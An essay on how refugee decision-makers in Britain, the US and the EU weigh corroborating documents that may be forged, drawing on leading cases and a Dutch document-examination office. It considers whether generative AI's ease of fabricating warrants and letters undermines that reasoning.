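# Whether generative AI breaks the use of corroborating evidence in refugee decisions

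## How refugee claims are decided and what corroboration adds

The 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol define a refugee as a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot turn to that country for protection or, because of the fear, will not. States that have joined the Convention must decide which of the people asking for protection meet this definition. They mostly do this by interviewing the claimant (also called an applicant, appellant or petitioner in national laws) and judging whether to believe the answers.

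Refugee claimants often support their accounts with arrest warrants, letters from relatives, hospital records, photographs of demonstrations and screenshots of social media posts. Lawyers call this material corroboration, meaning evidence other than the claimant's own account that makes the account more likely to be true. Generative AI models, which produce new text, images, sound or video on request, can now easily imitate much of it. Whether that ruins corroboration or only weakens it depends on what corroboration contributed to decisions before these models existed.

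### Who decides, and on what

The Refugee Convention sets no procedure for deciding claims. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, publishes a *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* to guide officials, in which it accepts that each state will choose its own arrangements. In Britain, an official of the Home Office, the interior ministry, interviews the claimant and decides. A claimant who loses can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge looks at the evidence again, and then to the Upper Tribunal on points of law. In the United States, an asylum officer or an immigration judge makes the first decision. The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews the judge's decisions, and a federal appeals court can review the Board's. Each European Union country has its own deciding authority and courts, which work under common EU rules.

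Refugee decision-makers must settle whether a claimant's story is credible and, if it is, whether conditions in the country would put the claimant at risk on return. Thomas (2009) separates these questions in *The assessment of expert evidence in asylum appeals*, a paper that draws on observed hearings and interviews with British immigration judges. Public sources can often answer the second question because it concerns whole groups of people. The first concerns one person, and the claimant is often the only person in the room who knows the answer. Thomas observes that there is no objective way to know whether a decision on the facts was correct, so no country knows how often its decision-makers believe a false story or reject a true one.

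Some claimants submit very little evidence. In the Upper Tribunal case *DS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an Afghan man said that the Taliban had demanded the use of his family's house for attacks on an American base, beaten his father, killed his uncle and tried to recruit him. For his appeal he submitted a short witness statement and 14 pages of articles, some on human rights in Afghanistan and some on why many Afghans struggle to give an accurate date of birth. He submitted no warrant, letter or photograph. The articles about birth dates helped him somewhat, as the first judge accepted that his confusion about his age did not damage the core of his story. But she disbelieved the story, largely because she found it implausible that the Taliban had let him get away so often.

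### Why the papers are missing

According to UNHCR, most people fleeing persecution arrive with the barest necessities and very often without even personal documents. Pickup and Nollet's practice guide for lawyers who handle British asylum appeals explains why documents are often missing. Secret detention leaves no court file. Doctors may be too frightened to write down what they treated, and an outlawed party seldom issues membership cards. Carrying incriminating papers out through an airport is risky, as it is for relatives to post them later, and papers are easily lost on a long journey.

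Refugee law often rules out checking a doubtful certificate with the office that issued it, as people in most other fields would, because the office belongs to the state the claimant fears. Pickup and Nollet warn that a local lawyer hired by the claimant's side to search court records may report the enquiry to the authorities. They cite a 2017 Upper Tribunal ruling on Sri Lanka in which the judges recognised that some countries' courts are closely connected to the persecutor.

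They still advise claimants to look for corroborating evidence. A former lawyer, a human rights group or a newspaper archive may have some, and a British tribunal held in 2002 that it could normally assume an article was obtainable if the newspaper was still in print. A claimant who could have obtained such evidence but did not will need to explain why.

### How sure the decision-maker must be

Refugee claims concern future persecution, which nobody can prove. In December 1987 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a claimant need only show a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution on return. The judges drew on an earlier case in which Lord Diplock had reasoned from how grave the consequences would be if a court guessed wrong. The Upper Tribunal accepts a risk as low as one in ten.

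For past events, the Court of Appeal in *Karanakaran* (2000) adopted an approach that sorts evidence into four groups: what the decision-maker is certain of, what is probably true, what deserves some credence without being probable, and what deserves none. The decision-maker keeps the third group, which a civil court would drop, and may discard a claimed event only if there is no real doubt that it did not happen.

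Parliament changed part of this with the *Nationality and Borders Act 2022*. For claims made on or after 28 June 2022, section 32 splits the decision into two stages. The decision-maker first determines, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), whether the claimant has a characteristic that could cause them to fear persecution (such as a political opinion they hold or that the persecutor attributes to them) and whether they fear persecution because of it. If both are established, the decision-maker then assesses risk on return and protection at home, where the old low threshold still applies.

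Judges found the new test hard to apply, and in August 2026 the Upper Tribunal used *DS* to explain it. Only the two opening questions are decided on the balance of probabilities. The individual facts behind them don't have to meet that standard, so a judge who thinks an arrest merely possible must still give it whatever weight it deserves. Claims under the European Convention on Human Rights, which usually rest on the same events, are decided on the low threshold throughout. The first judge had assessed the Afghan man's whole account on the balance of probabilities and then let the result decide his human rights claim as well. The Home Office conceded both errors, and the Upper Tribunal ordered a fresh hearing. The decision is "unreported", which limits its use as a precedent, but the chamber's president sat on the panel, which plainly wrote the decision as guidance.

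### When a claimant needs corroboration

Documents are never an automatic requirement in any of the main systems. They differ in how much trouble a claimant is in without them.

Under UNHCR's Handbook, the claimant bears the burden of proof but shares the duty of finding the facts with the official, who in some cases should look for evidence on the claimant's behalf. If proof is still lacking, the claimant should get the benefit of the doubt. This applies only after the official has obtained and checked all available evidence and is satisfied that the claimant is generally credible, and the claimant's statements must be coherent, plausible and consistent with generally known facts. People who quote the phrase "benefit of the doubt" tend to leave out these conditions. British courts give the Handbook considerable weight but don't treat it as binding.

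Pickup and Nollet explain that, under paragraph 339L of Britain's Immigration Rules, a decision-maker may not reject an account simply because nothing corroborates it. The Upper Tribunal confirmed in *DS* that missing evidence counts against a claimant only if it was reasonably available. But producing a warrant does not shift the burden of proof to the government, according to a 2018 ruling that Pickup and Nollet cite.

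The EU rule used to sit in Article 4(5) of the 2011 Qualification Directive, whose text the judges quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *LH v Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021), a case about documents that nobody could authenticate. Unsupported parts of a claimant's statements needed no confirmation if five conditions held:

- the claimant had made a genuine effort to substantiate the claim;
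- they had submitted everything relevant that they had, and explained satisfactorily what was missing;
- their statements were coherent and plausible and did not contradict the available information;
- they had applied at the earliest possible time, or had good reason for the delay;
- the authority had accepted their general credibility.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2024) has applied in place of the Directive since 1 July 2026. A regulation binds directly, while a directive works through national legislation, and the EU's stated purpose was more convergence between countries. Recital 27, in the Regulation's opening statement of reasons, keeps most of the old conditions and explicitly uses the words "benefit of the doubt". The visible change is that the recital treats a late application as something to take into account when judging general credibility, whereas the Directive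 made promptness a separate condition.

American law is harder on claimants without documents. According to Reed (2017), no single standard governed when an immigration judge could require corroboration until Congress set one in the REAL ID Act of 2005. The clause, which a U.S. Department of Justice brief quotes in full, allows a claim to succeed on testimony alone if the testimony is credible, persuasive and specific. But a judge may still require corroboration of credible testimony, and the claimant must then provide it unless they do not have the evidence and "cannot reasonably obtain" it.

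So an American judge can believe a claimant and still refuse the claim. An appeals ruling on FindLaw also states that failure to corroborate can be enough on its own to lose. In *Pinel-Gomez v. Garland*, published by Justia, an immigration judge had refused a man's claim because he lacked documents, and the Board had upheld the refusal. The appeals court held that the Board must consider afresh whether corroboration was required, but should accept the judge's finding on whether the man could have obtained it unless that finding was clearly erroneous. Reed adds that the federal appeals courts disagree on whether a judge must warn the claimant before the decision that more evidence is needed.

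In *Trump-Proofing Your Asylum Application (Part 1)*, written for The Asylumist in late 2025, an American asylum lawyer reports that decision-makers have become more suspicious of fraud and can always find something missing, however much the claimant files. The lawyer advises former party members to consider photographs at party events, membership papers, donation receipts, letters from party leaders and acquaintances, and social media posts.

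That kind of pressure affects honest people too. Someone with a true story and no papers has a motive to forge some, which is one reason a forged document is weaker evidence of a false claim than it looks. UNHCR tells officials that untrue statements are not by themselves a ground for refusal. The Upper Tribunal's list of principles that survived the 2022 Act includes a warning against dismissing an appeal merely because the claimant lied.

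### The kinds of corroboration

What separates one kind of corroboration from another, for present purposes, is who stands behind it.

| Kind | Typical items | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Official papers | Arrest warrants, court files, release orders, call-up papers, police reports | The office that issued them, or a lawyer with access to its records |
| Private letters | Letters and emails from relatives, friends or party colleagues | The writer, if the decision-maker can reach them |
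| Photographs and posts | Pictures of protests or injuries, social media activity | Other people who were there, or the company that hosts the account |
| Medical reports | Descriptions of scars, psychological assessments | The clinician who examined the claimant |
| Live witnesses | Relatives or fellow activists who give evidence in person | The witness, under questioning |
| Country information | Reports by governments, human rights groups and the press; reports by country experts | The publisher or expert, and any reader who compares other sources |

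Even confirmed evidence may prove less than it seems to. A doctor can call a scar consistent with torture, but as Thomas explains, other causes may fit it equally well. In the British appeals he studied, experts normally sent a written report and did not attend, so no one could question them. The claimant's side commissioned nearly all the reports and had no reason to file one that hurt the case. Judges were liable to give the reports less weight because they knew this.

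A claimant's story is somewhat more credible when it matches published reports on conditions in their country, but a false claimant can read the same reports.

### How much a document should move a decision-maker

Statisticians have a measure for the strength of a piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio. It is the frequency with which the evidence turns up when the claim is true, divided by the frequency with which it turns up when the claim is false. The ratio works on odds (the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false) in this way:

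posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the state of belief before the evidence, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

In a hypothetical example, 40 of every 100 claimants with true stories produce a document such as an arrest warrant, as do 10 of every 100 with false stories. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 10, or 4. A decision-maker who starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 4 to 1 after seeing the document, which is an 80% probability that the claim is true. The counts give the same result, since 40 of the 50 claimants with a document are telling the truth.

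Lacking a document is weaker evidence against a claim than having one is for it. Sixty of the true claimants and 90 of the false ones have no document, so the ratio is 60 divided by 90, or two thirds. Even odds that a claim is true therefore fall to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. The drop is smaller than the rise because most claimants of both kinds have no document.

That small drop has a large effect under the British threshold. Suppose for simplicity that the claimant's political opinion and fear depend entirely on whether the story is true. If the chance that it is true is 40%, a refugee claim made since June 2022 fails at the first stage. Under the older approach it might well have succeeded, because if a true story meant a one-in-two risk of persecution on return, the overall risk would be at least one in five, double what the law requires. A human rights claim on the same facts could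 still succeed on that basis.

British judges do not calculate like this, and some would object to the attempt. In *Karanakaran* Lord Justice Sedley called it fallacious to think of probability as a uniform criterion of fact-finding. A more practical objection follows from Thomas's point about unknowable outcomes. Nobody learns which claims were true, so nobody can measure how often true and false claimants produce warrants, and figures like the 40 and the 10 cannot be taken from data.

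The formula still helps to separate two judgements. The prior odds reflect how far the decision-maker believes the claimant on the basis of the interview, and the ratio reflects how much the document should shift that belief. Pickup and Nollet describe Home Office representatives who argue that a document deserves no weight until the judge has found the claimant credible. A judge who agrees has set the ratio at 1 without looking at the document. In a 2004 Syrian case an adjudicator did much the same, and the appeal tribunal called it putting the cart before the horse. A document can carry considerable weight even when the judge doubts the claimant. With the invented numbers, a claimant whom the judge thinks only 20% likely to be truthful starts at odds of 1 to 4, and the warrant brings them to evens.

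### Why two documents from one source count for less

Multiplying ratios works only if the items are independent, meaning that among true claims, and separately among false ones, having one item does not make a claimant more likely to have the other.

Some of the 40 true claimants and 10 false ones who have a warrant may also have a letter from a clinic that has no connection with it. If the letter is as strong as the warrant, 16 of the 40 will have one and only 1 of the 10. The odds that a claimant with both papers has a true claim are then 16 to 1, or about 94%. The result is different if each claimant got both papers through the same cousin. A cousin willing to forge the warrant is unlikely to balk at forging the letter, and an honest cousin who found one genuine paper will probably find the other. If 36 of the 40 and 9 of the 10 have both, the odds are still 4 to 1, the same as with the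 warrant alone, so the letter adds no evidence.

Practitioners apply this reasoning without doing the calculation. The Asylumist warns that witness letters with the same format or similar phrasing look suspicious, since a shared style can suggest a shared author. Pickup and Nollet advise lawyers to contact sources directly rather than through the claimant, and to file a statement explaining how each document arrived. They also cite a Pakistani case in which the judge dismissed a letter because he disbelieved the claimant. The Upper Tribunal objected that the letter was free-standing evidence, which he should have considered separately.

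### What generative models can make

A generative model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of text, pictures, recordings or video and uses them to produce similar items from a short instruction. By late 2026, models that anyone can use can write a fluent letter, medical note or police report in most widely spoken languages. They can produce photographs of events that never happened and images of documents with legible text, stamps and signatures. They can also alter a real photograph by swapping a face, a date or the slogan on a banner, copy a voice from a short sample, and make brief video clips with matching sound. Synthetic evidence is any such item that a generative model has made or materially altered and that somebody offers as a record of real events.

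A generative model produces a file, so forging a warrant on the right paper with an ink stamp still takes a printer and some skill. But a great many claimants submit scans and screenshots, often because that is all a relative could safely send. A model also cannot enter a case in a court's register or answer a judge's questions in place of a witness. The people in the right-hand column of the table can therefore still expose a fabrication if someone can ask them, but usually no one can when the documents are official papers from a persecuting state.

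In the example, cheap fabrication would first raise the 10, the number of false claimants who present a document. Experiments could partly show by how much. But false claimants with money could buy official documents with false contents long before image models existed. Pickup and Nollet quote the British appeal tribunal's remark from 2002 that in certain countries the proper office will issue a birth, death or marriage certificate with untrue contents for a "fee".

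## Three European rulings on documents that may be forged

The remark about certificates with untrue contents, sold for a "fee", comes from the appeal of Tanveer Ahmed, a Pakistani man, in which British judges settled how to treat a document that may be false. Courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg later required officials to make simple enquiries and forbade them to disregard a document merely because nobody could authenticate it. All these rulings predate the image generators now in public use, but in most of them the judges or one of the parties assumed that official papers were easy to fake.

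### The warrant from Pakistan

Ahmed arrived in Britain in May 2000 and claimed asylum three days later. He said he was a local general secretary of the MQM, a political party, and had taken over the post after his brother, the previous holder, was killed. Ahmed was one of four suspects in the December 1999 murder of a member of a breakaway faction. The police held him for three days, released him for lack of evidence and then arrested him several more times. After another suspect died, Ahmed's party got him out of the country.

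Ahmed filed an arrest warrant, a letter from the party, some newspaper cuttings and a First Information Report (FIR), the police report that opens a criminal case in Pakistan. The adjudicator, as the judge at the first appeal was then called, thought the FIR and the warrant were probably not genuine. Ahmed was vague about how a friend had obtained them. His family had supposedly received several other warrants, but he produced none of them. At the next appeal, his lawyer conceded that the names on the warrant were not identical to his, and she could not explain why one document mentioned a payment of 50,000 rupees.

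The adjudicator then asked whether the story could be true even if the papers were false. (American law is harsher on a claimant who files a false document.) He accepted that the police had arrested Ahmed twice, but not that they would so readily have released a man they seriously suspected of murdering a political opponent.

At the first hearing, the Home Office's representative had called the documents forgeries, although nobody had examined them. Ahmed's lawyer argued that the Home Office therefore had to prove they were forged, and earlier decisions supported her. In 1998, an appeal panel had described it as settled law that the Home Office must prove any forgery it specifically alleges. In 1999, another panel required the Home Office to show that certain blacklists were "not authentic", with reasonable doubts counting in the claimant's favour. A High Court judge endorsed the principle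 in 2000, but the government's barrister had declined to contest it.

Two other High Court judges were more sceptical that summer. Mr Justice Newman held that the document itself could provide the evidence of forgery. Mr Justice Langley doubted that the burden of proof was a sensible place to start. He wrote that the papers in these cases ranged from apparently authentic originals from recognisable government sources to poor, unverifiable photocopies, and that a judge could rationally find that such photocopies added nothing.

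The Immigration Appeal Tribunal's *Ahmed (Documents unreliable and forged) Pakistan* (2002) settled the dispute by holding that the question is almost always whether a document is one "upon which reliance should properly be placed", not whether it is forged. The claimant must show this, as with any other evidence, and the decision-maker decides it after considering everything "in the round". The Home Office must prove forgery only if it alleges it, which it should do very rarely and never without evidence. If it fails, the claimant must still show that the document is reliable. Ahmed lost the case. The decision was "starred", which made it binding on every immigration judge below the higher courts, and judges still follow it.

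### Form and content

The Home Office's representative had told the panel that Ahmed's papers could be genuine documents containing true or false information, or forged documents containing true or false information. The judges based their reasoning on this distinction between form and content. Form concerns authenticity, meaning whether the body or person named on a document really issued it. Content bears on reliability, meaning whether a decision-maker can depend on what the document says.

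| | Contents true | Contents false |
|---|---|---|
| **The named office issued it** | An ordinary warrant for a wanted man | A birth certificate that a clerk sold for a "fee" |
| **Somebody else made it** | A forged replacement for a warrant that really exists | An invention from start to finish |

A refugee claim depends on the columns of this table, but most tests of a document, from studying its paper and print to telephoning the issuing office, distinguish only the rows. The sold certificate passes all of them, while the forged replacement fails them all even though the man it names is in danger. The Immigration Appeal Tribunal therefore called it "a dangerous oversimplification" to ask only whether a document is forged.

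As British judges pointed out in a later case, a First Information Report (FIR), a type of police report, records that one person has accused another. Even an authentic FIR does not show that the police believed the accusation, let alone that it was true.

### The emails from New Delhi

The panel in Ahmed's case also held that the Home Office had no general obligation to investigate claimants' documents, because there were so many and enquiries abroad were costly and difficult. Ten years later the European Court of Human Rights limited that freedom in *Singh et autres c. Belgique* (2012). The court hears complaints that states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 3 of the Convention prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, which includes sending someone to a country where they face a real risk of it. Article 13 guarantees an effective remedy.

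A couple and their three children landed at Brussels airport from Moscow in March 2011. They said they were Afghan Sikhs who had fled to India in 1992, later lived in Russia, and returned to Kabul in 2009 but did not feel safe there. They carried identity papers and copies of pages from their Afghan passports. The Belgian asylum office did not believe they were Afghans, partly because the mother knew too little about Afghanistan and spoke poor Pashto.

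For their appeal, the family's lawyer obtained emails from a UNHCR official in New Delhi, forwarded by UNHCR's partner organisation in Belgium. The attached statements recorded that the agency had registered both parents as refugees in 1993, and gave their registration numbers and the dates each had left for Afghanistan. The Belgian appeal tribunal gave these no weight because such documents were easy to falsify and the family had not supplied the originals. It dismissed the appeal on 24 May. Officials booked the family onto a flight to Moscow on 30 May, and the Strasbourg court stopped the removal that day.

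The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the Belgian authorities were entitled to doubt the family's account, but found that they should have checked the attestations. These were central to the claim and confirmed dates that the family had already given in interviews, and a message to UNHCR would easily have established whether they were real. Where a mistake could expose people to irreversible harm, the authorities had to be as rigorous as possible. The Belgian tribunal had no investigating powers of its own, but this did not excuse it, because it could have cancelled the refusal and sent the case back. The judges unanimously found a breach of Article 13 taken together with Article 3.

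The attachments deserved attention because a named official in a known office could say whether they were genuine. Nobody in the case had to show that they were hard to fake, and anyone with a scanner and a word processor could have made them in 2011.

### How British judges narrowed the duty to check

Lawyers in Britain soon argued that the Home Office must now verify whatever it could. The first reported decision on this argument was the Upper Tribunal's *MJ (Singh v Belgium)* (2013). MJ, an Afghan, had belonged to the armed movement Hizb-i-Islami until 2001. He filed letters from the movement telling him to return, and others from the police. One letter, from a faction that had sided with the government, gave contact details, and his lawyer said the Home Office should have used them. The first judge thought it "wholly unrealistic" to phone Hizb-i-Islami officers in Kabul, and the Upper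 Tribunal agreed. The documents in *Singh v Belgium* had come from an unimpeachable source and were easy to check, and the *Ahmed* decision had always left room for such exceptional cases.

The panel in *MJ* also addressed the government representative's statement that MJ's documents could easily be forgeries. The judges observed that this was "some distance from an assertion that it is a forgery", a point that has become more important since.

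The leading case concerns a Sri Lankan known as PJ, whose sister, brother and father had all died while fighting or working for the Tamil Tigers. The police had held him overnight in 2007 after somebody found a bomb near his home, and he later came to Britain as a student. In 2012 a Colombo lawyer copied a court file for his British solicitors. The file contained a police report linking him to the bomb and a magistrate's letter asking the immigration service to arrest him if he came back. The Home Office refused his claim, relying on a letter in which the British High Commission reported that forged documents were easy to obtain throughout Sri Lanka. His solicitors then asked a second, more senior lawyer to get the file again. That lawyer's junior brought back matching copies with a new court stamp, but two levels of tribunal still rejected the documents.

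In 2014 the Court of Appeal refused to presume that documents obtained by lawyers are genuine. Lord Justice Fulford limited the duty to verify to documents that are central to the claim and whose authenticity and reliability a simple enquiry would conclusively settle. He added that such an enquiry is often impossible, because it may endanger the claimant's family or force British officials to investigate secretly in a foreign country. The claimant, PJ, still won because neither tribunal had explained how he could have planted a forged magistrate's letter in a court's own records for two lawyers to find on separate days.

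PJ's case went back for a fresh hearing, described in the Upper Tribunal's *AA/04690/2012 & ors* (2014). By then a third Sri Lankan lawyer had searched the police lock-up register, two court files and the immigration service's copy of the magistrate's notice, and found every entry in place. He noted that his task was to verify the documents, not to judge their contents. PJ did not give evidence at the hearing. The Home Office, which had had the papers since April 2012, asked for time to make its own enquiries. The judges refused this request and allowed the appeal.

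The current British statement of the duty is in the Upper Tribunal's *QC (verification of documents; Mibanga duty) China* (2021). The Home Office must verify a document only if three conditions hold together:

- the document is central to the claim;
- the Home Office can easily authenticate it;
- authentication is unlikely to leave any live dispute about the truth of the contents.

If the Home Office neglects the duty, it can no longer dispute that the document is authentic. It may still dispute that the contents are true, and the judge must still weigh the document against all the other evidence.

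QC was a Chinese man in Glasgow who said he was wanted as a Tibetan Buddhist and supporter of Tibetan independence. His solicitors sent in a photocopied arrest warrant the day before the hearing. The judges held that the Home Office had no duty to check it, partly because it came so late but mainly because it was an unremarkable example of the documents immigration judges see every day. They wrote that requiring the Home Office to verify all such documents would severely impair the appeal system.

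So the duty rarely covers the documents that claimants most often need to prove genuine. A warrant from a persecuting state will usually fail the second condition, and where corruption is common it will fail the third as well. The duty helps claimants more when their evidence comes from a UN agency, a foreign hospital or an established charity.

### Copies from Tehran

In *M.A. v. Switzerland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights asked more of officials. M.A., an Iranian, said he had marched against the government after the disputed 2009 election and had fled after a revolutionary court summoned him. At his first interview in Switzerland, he handed over what he said was the original summons. The interview was brief, and the official noted that a staff shortage had kept him from taking the facts in detail. The second interview came 21 months later. The migration office compared the two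 accounts, found discrepancies about a house search, his hiding places and the arrest of friends, and rejected the claim.

While preparing his appeal, M.A. phoned home and learned of a second summons and of a judgment passed in his absence, which sentenced him to seven years in prison, a fine and 70 lashes. His family emailed copies because they feared the authorities would open a parcel containing the originals. He suggested that the Swiss embassy in Tehran could examine the originals. A single judge dismissed the appeal without responding to this suggestion, holding that copies had no probative value.

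The European Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to one that sending M.A. back would breach Article 3. It said that it could not itself decide whether the documents were authentic, but that the Swiss authorities had never properly challenged them. The authorities had argued that such papers could be bought in Iran. The judges called this a "generalised allegation" that did not justify deciding on the interviews alone. The court found that originals would have been better evidence, but that M.A. had credibly explained why he lacked them and had done all that could be expected of him. The remaining doubts therefore had to be resolved in his favour.

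Judge Kjølbro dissented. He pointed to a British government report on how easy it was to obtain forged and fraudulent official documents in Iran, and argued that documents matter most when credibility is borderline, because a credible claimant hardly needs them and they will seldom rescue a clearly unreliable one. The arithmetic partly supports him. The imaginary warrant from the earlier example, which helped an undecided judge so much, adds only seven points for a claimant already thought 90% likely to be truthful, and raises one at 5% to about 17%. But the British standard requires only a one-in-ten risk, so 17% can be enough if a true story means a flogging, and documents can matter even for people whom the decision-maker mostly disbelieves.

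### An Afghan driver's originals

In the Strasbourg cases, officials had looked at the documents and dismissed them. In the Netherlands, the rules on repeat claims let officials skip looking at documents altogether until the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, heard the case of an Afghan known as LH.

LH had driven the director of an Afghan government department for about three and a half years. The Dutch authorities believed that the Taliban had ambushed the car several times in 2015, but not that they had then threatened to kill LH unless he handed over his employer. The refusal of his asylum claim became final in March 2018. Six months later he applied again with new papers, among them originals of documents he had previously filed as copies. They included a fire service statement that his house had burned down, bearing witnesses' fingerprints,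 and a statement from his employer.

A desk examination could not establish whether the papers were authentic. It found nothing wrong with them either, and the Dutch court that heard LH's appeal stressed that the government had no specific doubts. But a repeat claim gets a full examination only if it includes something new, and under Dutch case law a document of unproven authenticity did not count as new. The government therefore declared LH's claim inadmissible without interviewing him, though officials would have taken the papers into account in a first claim.

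The EU judges held in June 2021 that this was unlawful, based on the wording of the directives. The rules define the material of a claim as the claimant's statements and "all the documentation" at his disposal. They do not require the documents to be authenticated first, and they do not distinguish between first and repeat claims. Even clearly false statements justify rejecting a claim only if they make it unconvincing, so the authorities have to read them before deciding. The authorities must therefore ask first whether a document is new, meaning that nobody has examined it before, and then whether it adds significantly to the claimant's chance of protection. The document does not have to convince them at that stage.

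The directives also oblige the state to assess the evidence "in cooperation with the applicant". LH argued that he could not afford an expert and that the government was better placed to contact the Afghan fire service. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the duty to cooperate continues when a document cannot be authenticated, so a state may not leave the claimant to prove authenticity alone and refuse to consider the document until he does. It did not decide whether cooperation requires an interview, a laboratory report or a letter to Kabul.

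In a letter to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021), the Dutch minister acknowledged that the ruling contradicted the settled case law of the country's highest administrative court, which had also excluded copies and documents from sources it did not consider objective. She still expected officials to refuse most of the reopened claims as unfounded, since documents of this kind did not guarantee that a first claim would succeed either. The ruling entitled LH to have his documents assessed, but it did not set how much weight officials should give them.

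Two EU regulations have since replaced the directives the judges interpreted. The procedures regulation covers claims made since 12 June 2026 and keeps a preliminary examination in which officials look for new elements that significantly increase the chance of protection. The 2021 ruling's reasoning fits that wording well. The ruling does not bind British judges, because it came after the United Kingdom had left the EU's legal order. Lawyers elsewhere can use it against attempts to distrust a whole class of evidence.

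### Disbelieving the person first

Weighing a document "in the round" allows a judge who has already decided that the claimant is lying to conclude that the document must be false too. The English Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in 2005, in the case of a Congolese man named Mibanga. He said that rebels had tortured him, and a doctor had recorded scars all over his body that fitted his account, including marks consistent with leech bites and electric shocks. The adjudicator decided that he was not credible before considering the doctor's report, so the report could not help him. The court sent the case back. Mr Justice Wilson wrote that nobody can make a cake with only one ingredient, and that a fact-finder must survey all the evidence before reaching a conclusion. Lawyers call this the *Mibanga* duty.

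Scottish judges have since applied the point to documents. In *AR* (2017) a Pakistani man said he was at risk because he was gay. He submitted a police report of a complaint by another man's father and a 2003 newspaper article in which the father made the same accusation. The first judge rejected the documents because he doubted the man. Lord Malcolm objected that this risked excluding evidence before anyone had weighed it. He proposed that judges first ask whether the documents support the claim, then whether anything in the documents themselves is a reason to reject them, and, if not, how they affect the doubts about the claimant.

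A year later, in a case about Iranian converts to Christianity, Lord Glennie said that a church member's belief in a conversion may lose its value as evidence if it rests only on what the claimant told him and the claimant is not credible. But he found it hard to see why a claimant's dishonesty should reduce the weight of evidence from a wholly independent source.

QC's lawyer relied on these Scottish rulings. The judge had found that QC knew almost nothing about Tibetan Buddhism. QC had told officials that there was no Buddhism in Britain, though Glasgow has a Tibetan Buddhist centre. The judge therefore concluded that QC's arrest warrant was "evidentially neutral", and the Upper Tribunal upheld the decision. It held that the *Mibanga* duty does not dictate the order in which a judge takes the evidence, because "one has to start somewhere". A judge must consider everything relevant and give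 adequate reasons, and must explain more when rejecting a document that looks more cogent. As an example of a document that a judge can reject in a sentence, the panel gave an Afghan warrant recording an arrest on a day when fingerprint records show the claimant was in detention in Germany. QC's judge, moreover, had not called the warrant another of QC's lies.

This answers part of the criticism, because a judge has to begin somewhere and some accounts are so flawed that a photocopy cannot make them credible. But treating the warrant as "neutral" again gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, and the judge had reached that value from his opinion of QC. The better reasons concerned the warrant itself, which QC had not mentioned at interview and which turned up the day before the hearing. The Upper Tribunal also held that the warrant was irrelevant to whether QC practised the religion on which he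 had based his claim. Yet the warrant was for Tibetan separatism. If the Chinese police issued it, they would arrest him even if he knew little about the religion, and refugee law protects people for opinions that their persecutors wrongly attribute to them.

### What the rules still depend on

The judges in these rulings already assumed that documents were easy to forge, so generative AI does not contradict anything in them. It makes the documents in the bottom row of the table cheaper to produce, but does not change the trade in documents sold by corrupt clerks. A British judge has to decide only whether a warrant can be relied on, not whether a model made it. The evidence that rescued PJ's case is as strong as ever because it came from a court's own files.

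The methods judges have used in practice are more vulnerable to generative AI. Much of the reasoning in these cases rests on problems the judges noticed when reading the documents. Ahmed's warrant had the wrong name on it. MJ's letters from Hizb-i-Islami were vague about whom he should contact, and one asked him to clarify his position when he had been out of the country for four years. A forger who doesn't know the claimant's story, or doesn't think hard about it, makes mistakes like these. A language model given the claimant's witness statement can remove them in seconds.

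Offices that issue genuine documents make mistakes, so an honest claimant's papers may soon look worse than forged ones. Judges have sometimes allowed for such mistakes. In *AR* the Scottish court took small inconsistencies between the documents as a sign that they were genuine, asking why a forger would have left them in. But a forger using a model can ask it to include a few inconsistencies, so a judge can infer less from either the presence or absence of errors.

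A match between a document and an applicant's story loses value in the same way. The European Court of Human Rights thought that M.A.'s first summons made his account more plausible because it matched what he had said. That was reasonable when a match required either a real event or a well-briefed forger. A model can now write a summons, a party letter and a press cutting from one statement, all consistent with it and with each other. A judge who considers them in the round and counts three separate pieces of support makes the same mistake as one who counts the cousin's two papers separately.

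This does the most damage to Lord Malcolm's order of questions, although that order protects honest claimants best. The judge asks whether anything in the documents themselves is a reason to reject them, and for well-made synthetic documents the answer will usually be no. Judges who notice this may fall back on their impression of the claimant, the habit he was trying to break. His approach can survive if judges also ask how the document reached the court: who fetched it, from which office, and whether someone else could fetch it again. PJ's solicitors could answer those questions, but a claimant whose frightened sister photographed a summons at home often cannot.

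A wider duty to verify would help such claimants, but easier fabrication works against widening it. British judges have kept the duty narrow since 2002 largely because claimants file so many documents, and the number is likely to grow. The limit that M.A. won is less vulnerable to this pressure. Objecting that a computer could have made a document is like objecting that it could have been bought in Iran, and on the Strasbourg court's reasoning, a government that offers nothing more has not yet challenged the document.

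## A Dutch office that examines foreign documents

The officials who examined LH's papers could neither authenticate them nor find fault with them. In the Netherlands, specialists at the Document and Identity Office (Bureau Documenten) do this work. The office is a unit of the Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND), which decides asylum claims. Since 1994 it has examined foreign birth certificates, identity cards and marriage records, along with the arrest warrants, court judgments, call-up papers, medical records and newspapers that claimants file. The IND's *Vakbijlage Bureau Documenten*, a technical appendix last revised in June 2026, explains the office's reports to the officials who have to read them. It does not mention AI, but it sets out what an examiner needs before calling a document false, so one can work out which AI-generated documents could get past the office.

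### How an examination proceeds

The office scans every document in colour. Software identifies the type and country of origin, and an expert corrects the result where necessary. If the expert thinks the risk of fraud is low, the office reports a "Result of Digital Analysis", which means only that it has no objection to a decision on the application. Examiners look more closely at the rest and report their findings in a Declaration of Examination. The IND's *What does the Document and Identity Office do?*, a page for the public, lists three levels of examination: technical, tactical and empirical.

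In a technical examination, the examiner studies how the document was made. This includes checking the watermark and working out whether the text came from a printing press or an office printer. A stamp may turn out to be a printed image, and a passport photo may have been replaced. The office's microscopes magnify up to 700 times. Its spectral equipment uses different filters and colours of light to distinguish inks that look the same to the eye, which can expose a digit that was changed later. Another machine reveals the dents a pen left in the paper.

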